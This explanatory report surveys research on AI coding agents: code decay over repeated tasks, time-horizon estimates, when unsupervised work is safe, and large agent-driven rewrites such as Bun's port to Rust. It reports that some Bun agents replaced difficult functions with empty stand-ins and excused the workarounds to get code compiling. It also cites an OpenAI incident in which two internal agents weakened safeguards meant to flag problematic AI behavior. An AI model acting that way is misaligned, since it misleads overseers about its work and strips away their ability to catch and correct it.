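No model passed every test at every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages. Each stage repeats the tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5's figure was 28.1% when counting only the new tests at each stage.

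The researchers measured the code in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how far the program's complexity sits in a few tangled functions. Each function has a mass of

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

where complexity is the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has nine functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each, and one with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines. The nine small functions have a combined mass of 180 and the large one has a mass of 160, so erosion is 160/340, or 47%.

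Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to a program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. Across all runs, the average cost per stage more than doubled from the first stage to the last.

Code that people maintain also decays, but less. Average erosion was 34% in 473 open-source Python projects, compared with 68% in the agents' programs. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects. In the agents' programs it rose by 2.6 percentage points per stage, about five times the typical rise between sampled versions of the human projects. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because adding a whole feature changes a small program's averages far more than an ordinary update changes a large program's.

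### Agents that maintain existing projects

Established projects give agents a better start. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 pairs of versions from real Python projects, with the two versions in each pair separated by an average of 233 days and 71 recorded changes. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent read the failing tests and wrote up to five requirements, then a second agent changed the code.

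Most of the 20 models avoided regressions (changes that break a previously passing test) in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. The measure is strict, since a single broken test in any round counts. Newer models always scored higher overall than older ones from the same company, and the gains were largest among those released in 2026.

*SWE-EVO* (2025) measures whether an agent can make a whole release's worth of changes at once while keeping an average of 793 existing tests passing. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 21% of these tasks, compared with 65% on SWE-bench Verified. The result shows that large changes are hard, but it doesn't show whether an agent's earlier work makes later changes harder, because each task starts from code that people wrote.

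The earlier comparison from *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which agents did far worse in continuous work than on separate milestones, is better evidence that it does. The paper found that agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate but could not keep the old ones working. Broken features carried over into later milestones, and most of the milestones that agents completed without any failing test came early in the sequence.

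### What makes agents' code harder to build on

Pan and colleagues had agents do the same task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the agent's own earlier changes, to rule out the possibility that later tasks are simply harder. They tested five coding systems, with two models each, on 100 sequences of three small tasks from 50 Python projects. This gave 1,996 pairs of attempts at second and third tasks.

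Agents' success rate on new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code. The gap was 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third. It was larger still when success also required passing all the tests from earlier tasks.

| State of the agent's earlier code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
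| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

The 1.9% is low partly because an agent that started from broken code succeeded only if it repaired that code as well as completing the new task. But even counting only the new tasks, these agents solved 7.6 points fewer. When the earlier code passed its tests, agents did about as well with their own code as with the developers'. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents' difficulties come mostly from unrepaired failures, not from working code that is awkward to build on.

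Failures would probably carry over less often in a well-run project than they did in the experiment. Agents never saw the tests for earlier tasks, so they couldn't directly check whether they had broken anything. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, which most teams would notice before moving on.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that agents tended to do worse when working on agent-written code than on human code, even when the agent-written code passed its tests. They removed the contents of some functions from real projects, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. They then asked an agent to do a further task on either the rewritten code or the human original. Agents did worse on the rewritten code in 12 of 16 combinations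 of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. Across the 406 tasks common to all four models, the average drop was about 5.5 points.

The two studies used different models, and Patel's team included larger tasks, which may explain why their results conflict. The models may also have seen the human originals in training. In both studies, common measures of complexity were poor predictors of when agents' earlier code would cause a later failure. Patel and colleagues found that small changes in behavior, such as an agent's function returning an empty value where the original would have reported an error, were a better predictor. Among tasks that succeeded on only one of the two versions, such a change multiplied the odds that the human version was the successful one by 1.83. But a language model that reviewed the failures traced only about a fifth of them to these changes, so most remain unexplained.

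### Projects that adopted agents

In benchmarks, agents work on the code alone, but in most real projects people can step in. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. It compared the changes in these projects after adoption with those in 1,380 similar projects that didn't adopt Cursor.

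Total code complexity rose by about 42% relative to the comparison group, and warnings from software that scans code for likely problems rose by 30%. Duplication did not change significantly. Much of the added complexity came from growth, since a bigger program has more paths through it. For a given program size, adoption raised complexity by about 9% and had no significant effect on warnings.

In the first month after adopting Cursor, developers added three to five times as much code, but the gain was gone after two months. Hao He and colleagues found that higher complexity slows later work. But they estimate that complexity would have had to rise by roughly 300% to cancel Cursor's effect on speed, so it can't be the whole explanation for the lost gain. They suspect that many developers became frustrated and stopped using the tool, but they inferred adoption from configuration files, which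 don't show how much developers kept using it.

Cursor was still a fairly early agent in that period. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) examined projects that adopted more autonomous agents and found similar increases, about 39% in complexity and 18% in warnings. The increases were about the same whether or not a project had used an AI editor before, but only projects new to such tools got a lasting gain in speed.

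Neither study found the general rise in duplication that Zechner's account of agents would predict. However, *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) offers some support for that account, reporting that the density of duplicated lines rose by 31.4% in the projects with the most elaborate arrangements for coordinating agents. It also found that projects with more structured instructions for agents generally lost less quality, although careful teams may simply be more likely to write such instructions.

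These studies cover months rather than years. In September 2026, *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, a plan for a larger study, still described the long-term effect of agents on maintainability as "largely unexplored".

### Can agents clean up faster than they make a mess?

The usual remedy for decay is refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) notes that teams often put it off in favor of new features. Agents make it take much less effort. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) spends about 20% of working time on refactoring and has agents do all of it, including removing duplicated and unused code. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI handed much of its weekly cleanup to background agents. Agents can also write the missing tests, such as one that checks the like button with two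 visitors, if someone points out the gap.

When agents refactor a codebase repeatedly, most of the benefit seems to come from the first pass. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes an experiment in which Codex and Claude Code, using five models in total, repeatedly refactored the same projects. Complexity and signs of poor design fell sharply in the first pass. Later passes brought little further improvement, but they added code and made its parts more dependent on one another.

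Orlanski and colleagues instead tried to prevent this decay by telling agents to avoid wordy and over-engineered code. With GPT-5.5, average erosion fell from 49% to 21%. At the average rate of 2.6 points per stage, it would take about 11 more stages to return to 49%. But in most cases the code still decayed as the agents extended it, and the share of stages at which GPT-5.5 passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

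Cleaner code might not help later agents much, because complexity predicted their failures poorly. It might help people more, but Patel and colleagues did not test how well people can build on agents' code. For agents, Pan's results suggest that keeping every earlier test and running it after each change matters more. Deng and colleagues found that agents did worst when they repeatedly edited the same files without running tests, though the agent that tested most also scored poorly.

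These results don't settle whether refactoring can keep up with the decay, because none of the studies alternated new features with refactoring over dozens of changes and compared how many later tasks succeeded with and without it.

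## Which tasks can agents finish without help?

Failures that one agent leaves behind make the next agent's work harder, so a firm that wants to stop having people check the work needs to know which tasks agents can finish correctly by themselves. Agents look much less capable in the records of firms that delegate their own work to them than they do on benchmarks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

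*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizons discussed earlier. Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To time them, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, asks them to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

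The S-shaped curve that METR then fits for each model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The number a reflects the model's ability, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The left side, called the log-odds, is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). Each doubling of the task length lowers the log-odds by b. If b is 0.4 and the horizon is 12 hours, the log-odds are 0.4 for a six-hour task and 0.8 for a three-hour task, which means success rates of about 60% and 69%.

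A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and repeated attempts in METR's data showed that the chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that could tell in advance which group a task belonged to could leave many of these tasks to the agent.

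METR also excludes jobs that are long only because they contain many separate pieces. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand agents could each take one.

### Horizons in 2026

Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of o3, an OpenAI model from spring 2025, at around 110 minutes. After correcting a statistical mistake in March, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, at about 12 hours. That is a 6.5-fold rise in ten months, or a doubling every 3.7 months, although METR enlarged its set of tasks in between. METR's original long-run estimate was a doubling every seven months.

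The pace surprised even some people who study it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls predicting in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Cotra does not take that estimate literally, because METR had few very long tasks and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

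METR's doubling time is more certain than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human timings, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timings were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people differ. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time itself could change if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

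In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker at judgment than at coding. When models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

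One explanation is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success, so the method works best when a program can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. The research organization Epoch AI found that recent AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check whether an answer is right. Much of an engineer's work in a large system is harder to check.

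### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) has the company's latest figures on how often agents finish the work its own researchers give them (reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

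Fitting METR's kind of curve through these figures, with each range represented by its middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives rough workplace horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed unaided, 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Completed unaided, 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are guesses because they lie far outside the range of the data, but the pattern is still worrying for unsupervised use. Although agents became much better at long tasks, their success rates in October also fell more gently with task length, so the estimated length at which they would succeed 80% of the time hardly changed.

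Success rates varied widely by task. Between August 1 and October 18, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without intervention in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. The estimate was 25% when they wrote code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. The gap may exist because training runs produce a steady stream of measurements, while serving code must handle heavy traffic that is hard to reproduce in a test. The tasks may also have differed in length.

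To produce these rates, OpenAI had to estimate how long a person would have needed for each task and whether the agent succeeded without intervention. The rates are closer to a measure of how often people intervened than of how often the code was right. A researcher might step in because the goal has changed or because it is quicker to finish the last part by hand, which would make the agent look worse. An agent can also finish unaided but leave a fault that nobody notices until later, which would make it look better.

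OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. For example, agents that complete 50% of routine four-to-eight-hour tasks and 10% of unfamiliar ones would have an overall success rate of 14% if a tenth of their tasks were routine. If researchers learned what agents are good at and six tenths of the tasks they delegated were routine, the rate would rise to 34%. That would reproduce almost the whole rise from March to October without any improvement in the models.

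Researchers could also have started giving agents harder tasks, in which case the figures understate the progress. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* offers some support for this. OpenAI sorted its agents' activity between January and August into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating findings, and found that researchers were giving agents more complex and longer-running tasks. Agents still did little high-level planning. A fair test would give the same tasks to the agents from March and October.

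An agent can be valuable even if it usually needs help. Asked a hypothetical question, the median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. In September, OpenAI announced in an earlier report, also titled *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on shorter tasks only if "can" means that the system sometimes succeeds. A system that only sometimes succeeds can be useful under human direction, but not as an unsupervised engineer.

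### Google's evidence

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. According to the report, some components are being automated, but "humans remain involved".

In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) asked Gemini 4 Argon to find and fix slow code in Google's toolkit for building agents, which has about 205,000 lines and nearly 17,000 tests. The model worked unattended for 11 hours. Engineers then reviewed its proposals, shipped two optimizations and rejected four. The two shipped optimizations reduced the time to prepare a long session by about 40% and made the package load 21% faster.

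This was a vendor's demonstration for a product launch, so it is weak evidence of how often such runs go well. But it shows that an agent can do useful work without help and still need people to decide which changes to merge. The agent worked alone overnight on a large existing program and produced two good changes. If it had also merged its own work, the four changes that the engineers rejected would have gone in too. The engineers rejected two thirds of the proposals even though they had chosen a job with thousands of existing tests and a result they could time.

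### Why workplace horizons are shorter

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated what agents can do. Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, into a METR-style horizon. For the best models on September 1, this gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's workplace horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Comparing each company's own models with their benchmark scores gives smaller ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

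One of the three objections Naam responds to is that ECI may be the wrong measure, and METR's direct results suggest that it does inflate the gap. According to METR's March note, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was a little over an hour. If it had doubled every four months, it would have reached about four and a half hours by October, not 26.7. That is about 20 times OpenAI's 12 to 16 minutes. The comparison is rough because it sets one company's model against another's workplace, but a 20-fold gap is still very large.

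Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Outsiders can't check this. METR examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers. According to Newsroom America, the study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Even a doubling wouldn't show how often agents finish without help, because an agent that fails most of the time can speed up research if its failures are easy to spot and discard.

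The last objection is that some workplace tasks are impossible. METR removes broken tasks when it finds them, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that nobody could do. Like flawed benchmark tasks, impossible tasks matter most at high success rates. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would need to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so the 80% horizon could be very short for reasons that have little to do with the agent. Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon less, but at 2.2 hours it is also far below METR's estimates.

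Some of the remaining gap comes from how task length is measured. METR's professionals start without any knowledge of the project, so METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the code. If an OpenAI researcher, who does know the code, works four times as fast as a newcomer, a two-hour task at OpenAI corresponds to an eight-hour task at METR, and a 20-fold gap shrinks to a fivefold one. Much of the rest probably comes from differences between the tasks. METR's are self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a program can grade. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and in its studies of pull requests, many changes that passed the tests were not fit to merge.

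Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis raises a different doubt about whether the same ratio between two horizons always represents the same improvement. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, estimated from the data and shared by all the systems. The curve shows how the difficulty of a task for AI varies with the time it takes a human. It was close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

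The new curves predicted held-out results better than METR's on all 12 measures the researchers used, mostly because they better fit older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest systems, so the reanalysis gives little reason to revise the recent horizons. The reanalysis matters more for Naam's comparison, because the workplace horizons of 9 and 12 minutes fall within the flat stretch. If OpenAI's tasks behave like METR's, a slight improvement in an agent could raise its horizon from 10 minutes to 30, which would reduce Naam's ratio by two thirds.

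Success rates are a steadier basis for comparison. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 implies that it would complete about 69% of three-hour tasks and 60% of six-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents, most likely running newer models, completed 46% and 35% of tasks of similar lengths, a gap of about 25 percentage points.

Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks represent real work, so their analysis can't establish whether they do. They cite evidence from other areas that the time a person needs for a task is only weakly related to AI success. METR found this in video understanding, and Mertens and colleagues found it across a broad range of economically relevant work. An engineer who considers only how long a task would take a person therefore leaves out much of what determines whether an agent will finish it.

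### A test of suitability

A task is better suited to unsupervised work if it has a clear specification, an easy independent check and quick feedback, and if its effects are reversible and failure would do little harm. The first three conditions affect whether the agent gets the work right or finds out that it hasn't. The last two don't affect whether the agent succeeds, only how much a failure matters.

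We can put the conditions together in a simple calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's work is wrong, *m* the share of errors that the automatic checks miss, and *d* the share of those that a human reviewer would catch. If an escaped error costs *L* on average and a review costs *r*, skipping the review saves money when

p × m × d × L < r

A clear specification lowers *p*, the chance that the agent is wrong, and a good independent check lowers *m*, the share of errors that go unnoticed. Quick feedback and reversible effects lower *L*, the loss from an escaped error, because someone can stop the damage early and undo it. For example, if an agent is wrong 20% of the time, the checks miss a quarter of its errors, and a reviewer would catch 60% of those, then a review prevents an escaped error in 3% of cases. A $60 review is therefore worth doing only if an escaped error would cost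 more than $2,000, so an agent with the same error rate can be safe to leave unsupervised on one task and not on another. This calculation is a poor guide where a failure could kill people or ruin the firm, since few firms would accept that risk just because the average loss was small.

The check has to be independent of the agent. It should not be based on the agent's reading of the task, because a misreading could put the same error in both the code and the test. It should also be outside the agent's control. EconoTimes reports that, according to an OpenAI incident report from October 2026, two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

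Here is how five tasks at the photo-sharing website would fare.

| Task | Clear specification | Cheap independent check | Quick feedback | Reversible | Low cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway script to chart last month's visits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faster photo search | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Like button | Has gaps | Yes, with a log of presses | Within a day | Yes | Yes |
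| Deleting unused photos | No | No | No | No | No |
| New rounding rule for refunds | If finance writes it down | Possible | Often slow | At a high price | No |

The throwaway script is the easiest case. The person who asked for the chart can check a few days against the site's own visitor counts and then delete the script, so nobody needs to read the code. But if the firm starts using the chart to set its advertising budget every month, the script is no longer throwaway, and a wrong number could be expensive.

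**A faster photo search** resembles Google's overnight job. The search must return the same photos as before in less time, and a program can compare the old and new results on thousands of real queries, so an agent can work on it all night. But Google's engineers rejected most of what their agent proposed, so it makes sense for someone to review the results before merging them, at least until the firm has learned which proposals it tends to reject and why.

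**The like button** looks just as simple, but the request doesn't mention two visitors pressing it at once, and the agent's test missed that case too. If the site keeps a separate log of presses, a nightly program can compare the log with the displayed counts and alert an engineer to restore the lost likes when they differ. The firm could then reasonably release the button without a line-by-line review, because a mistake would last about a day and annoy a few people.

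**Deleting unused photos** fails every condition, although the code might be only ten lines long and take an engineer half an hour. "Unused" could mean that nobody has viewed a photo for a year, but its owner may have stored it for safekeeping. No test can check whether the owner still wants it, and the owner may not complain until months after the photo is gone. The firm could instead have the agent move the photos to a holding area for 90 days and notify their owners, which would make most mistakes reversible and prompt owners to complain sooner. A person should still decide what counts as unused.

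**The refund rule** is also a small change, and it may be easy to specify. Once the finance staff have written down how to round each amount, a separate program can recalculate a year of past refunds and compare the results to the cent. That could give the firm more reason to trust the agent's code than a quick human reading would. But past refunds may not include every case, such as a partial refund in a newly accepted currency, and an error there could go unnoticed until the accounts fail to balance. By then, the firm may have paid thousands of people the wrong amount. A person should approve the change, and the firm should apply it to a small share of refunds first, with a daily limit on how much the new code can pay out.

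## How have agents rewritten very large programs?

The refund rule is easier to check than most changes because the firm can compare its results with a year of past refunds. A firm that rewrites a whole program in another programming language has a better comparison, because it can run the old program on any input to see what the new one should do. In 2026, agents rewrote programs of more than half a million lines using this kind of check. These projects are the strongest evidence against a simple compounding argument, because they would have had almost no chance of success under the *p*ⁿ model.

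### Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of the web, outside a browser. Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and uses it to run Claude Code. Until May 2026, Bun was written mostly in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how this led to a steady stream of crashes and memory leaks. The language Rust catches many of the mistakes that cause these problems before the program can run. But Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, estimated that rewriting 535,496 lines in Rust by hand would take three engineers who knew the code about a year.

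The old code served as the specification. Sumner wanted a translation so literal that the Rust would look like a machine's conversion of the Zig, and left improvements for later. Bun also had a test suite with 60,624 tests and almost 1.4 million comparisons on Linux. The tests were in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version.

Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents traced when the program could safely release each piece of memory. After a trial on three files, Sumner set the agents to work on all 1,448, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a fourth made the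 corrections.

None of the resulting code worked at first. When the agents tried to compile it, they got about 16,000 errors, or 11 per file. The compiler reported where each error was, and a script divided the errors among the agents. If a single faulty file had made the whole project fail, each file would have needed a 99.95% chance of being right for the project to have an even chance of success. Once the code compiled, the agents worked through failing commands and then failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of test files with failures had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port on May 14, 11 days after starting, when every test passed on all six platforms.

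Sumner supervised the agents closely. When they overwrote one another's work early on, Sumner banned the commands responsible. Some agents that were told to make the code compile replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behavior stopped within hours. In each case, Sumner changed the process that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand. Sumner also compared much of the Rust with the Zig and checked that the tests were really running. But the change added about a million lines, or some 92,000 a day, far too many for one person to read closely.

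By July 8, the team knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. The tests had evidently missed these faults, since the port passed every test before the merge. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the code to register a file was inside a check. Zig always runs such code, but Rust removes the whole check from the version that users get, so the fault did not appear in the developers' version. Another regression occurred because an agent had used 64 as a temporary value where the original had 2,048, and nobody replaced it. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects reached.

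Nineteen regressions in about 780,000 lines of Rust is one per 41,000 lines. That is about a twentieth of the defect rate McConnell cites for released Microsoft software, but the two figures are not comparable because Bun's covers less than two months and leaves out faults that the port inherited. Sumner's team also found that the new version, after further work, fixed 128 bugs present in the last Zig release. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes.

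Lockwood (2026) questions whether the rewrite was complete in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*. On July 27, Bun had gone 11 weeks without a numbered release, after releasing at least monthly since late 2022. Open pull requests from the project's bot had almost doubled in 18 days, from 1,277 to 2,475. Lockwood also points out that the stated $165,000 for AI use does not seem to include the cost of the computers that ran the tests.

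Lockwood is right that 11 days is the time it took to pass the tests, not to produce a finished release. Sumner wrote in July of having been confident enough to merge the port in May but not to release it, and the team had since completed 11 rounds of AI security review. The number of open pull requests is weak evidence of faults, because some may be improvements or duplicates. Meanwhile, the new code was already in heavy use. Claude Code had switched to it in June, and according to Sumner, hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, confirmed in July that the installed program contained the Rust version.

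### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub took a more gradual approach when it moved the harness behind its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the team wanted to embed the harness in programs written in six other languages. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, led the work. His article *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents.

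Sumner had rejected a gradual rewrite because it requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts. GitHub accepted the need for such code and chose a gradual rewrite. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), it used an interface that lets TypeScript programs call parts written in other languages, so the team could replace one component at a time while the rest of the harness kept running.

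In *Making the migration affordable*, Downie (2026) reports that each agent session had its own copy of the code, which avoided the collisions that Sumner's agents had at the start. To rewrite the component that coordinates Copilot's sessions, one agent session started 15 others, each on a separate branch. The old component showed what the new one should do, and the existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program as a user would, ran against the replacement code throughout.

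The work went in through 128 pull requests, averaging about 6,250 lines of Rust each. Teammates reviewed them and built the connections to other languages, but Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no person read all 800,000 lines. Toub estimated that the work took about $120,000 of AI use and three weeks of Toub's time. Even if Toub had done nothing but read for three 40-hour weeks, getting through all the code would have required a pace of about 6,700 lines an hour.

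The team shipped 135 releases during the migration, more than one a day. If a new fault appeared, engineers could first check the few components that had just changed, whereas Bun's users got all the new code at once. None of these figures measures how many faults reached users. Jovanović notes that running the new harness inside another program, the fastest way to run it, was still optional in October, so that version had probably been used less.

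Toub estimates that the project would have taken a team a year or two without agents. Both this estimate and Sumner's come from companies that sell the agents they used. Firms are also more likely to publicize a successful rewrite than an abandoned one, so we can't infer from these two projects how often such rewrites succeed. But the projects show that agents can produce a working program of this size without anyone reading every line.

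### A compiler and a browser

In early 2026, agents also built two large programs from scratch: a C compiler at Anthropic and a web browser called FastRender at Cursor. In both projects, the agents followed public standards instead of translating an old version.

Nicholas Carlini, who ran the compiler experiment, reported that 16 agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could compile the Linux operating system, but only after Carlini changed how the work was divided. At first, all the agents kept running into the same fault, because Linux either worked as a whole or didn't. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the files, chosen at random, and had the new compiler handle the rest. If Linux failed, the fault had to involve the files the new compiler had handled, so different agents could look for different faults.

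The compiler still had serious defects. It relied on GCC for part of Linux's startup code, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all optimizations turned off. Near the end of the project, new features and bug fixes often broke code that had worked.

Cursor reported that its agents wrote more than a million lines of browser code in about a week. Outside programmers could not compile the published code at first. Once they could, the browser displayed recognizable pages with visible faults. Judging whether a page looks right is harder than checking whether a compiled program gives the same output as it does when compiled with GCC, even though web standards are detailed.

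### Why the errors did not multiply

Agents made thousands of errors in these projects, but most of those errors did not accumulate, because the agents found and repaired them. Suppose a port starts with *E* errors that the checks can reveal. In each round, the agents repair a share *c* of the remaining errors, and each repair creates *b* new ones on average. After *k* rounds, the number left is

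E × (1 − c(1 − b))^k

If Bun's agents had started with 16,000 such errors, repaired 80% in each round and created one new error for every ten repairs, each round would have left 28% as many errors as it started with. About 28 errors would have been left after five rounds, and fewer than one after eight. The total shrinks as long as each repair creates less than one new error on average. In the *p*ⁿ model, *c* is zero because agents never repair anything.

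The old program also keeps one agent's mistake from misleading the next. In ChainSWE, agents did far worse when they had to build on their own earlier changes. But an agent translating one of Bun's files could always consult the original Zig code, which already worked, even if another agent had translated the previous file badly.

The strictest way to use an old program to check a rewrite is to require exactly the same output from both. Willison (2026) quotes an account of a developer who used Claude Code and Codex to port parts of the JavaScript engine of Ladybird, another web browser, to Rust. The developer gave the agents hundreds of small instructions and required the output of the old and new versions to match byte for byte. The port came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks instead of several months.

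Errors that no check reveals stay in the program however many rounds the agents complete. If they occur at a steady rate, twice as much code will contain about twice as many, and the chance that the whole program is flawless still falls exponentially as the program grows. Bun's port succeeded despite a few faults because users could tolerate them until the team fixed them, but such faults would not be tolerable in flight control software.

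An old program's answers are also not always right. Bun's agents copied an old mistake that let the program write one position past the end of a list, and the lower filename limit then made that mistake more likely to matter. If the photo site had its agents translate the first like button into Rust, the new button would lose likes as the old one did, and its test would still pass.

Agents also cannot match an old system's behavior if nobody compares the new system with it. Engineer's Codex warns that they tend to miss an old system's hidden behavior. Cloudflare's rebuild of Next.js is an example. *AI-assisted codebase rewrite*, an online reference page, reports that one engineer directed the work for about a week, spent about $1,100 on AI, and covered 94% of the framework's programming interface. The project had more than 2,000 tests, but not the one mentioned earlier that would have revealed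 a security fault.

### New systems

Most of the value in a new system lies in decisions that nobody has already made in an earlier program. *What's in a codebase?*, an essay on rewrites, calls an existing codebase "the most faithful spec of the product" because it is what users and engineers deal with every day. Bun's code contained five years of such decisions when the agents started, so the $165,000 did not have to pay for any of them. In Brooks's terms, the agents removed most of the accidental difficulty of changing languages, but people had already dealt with the essential difficulty of deciding what Bun should do.

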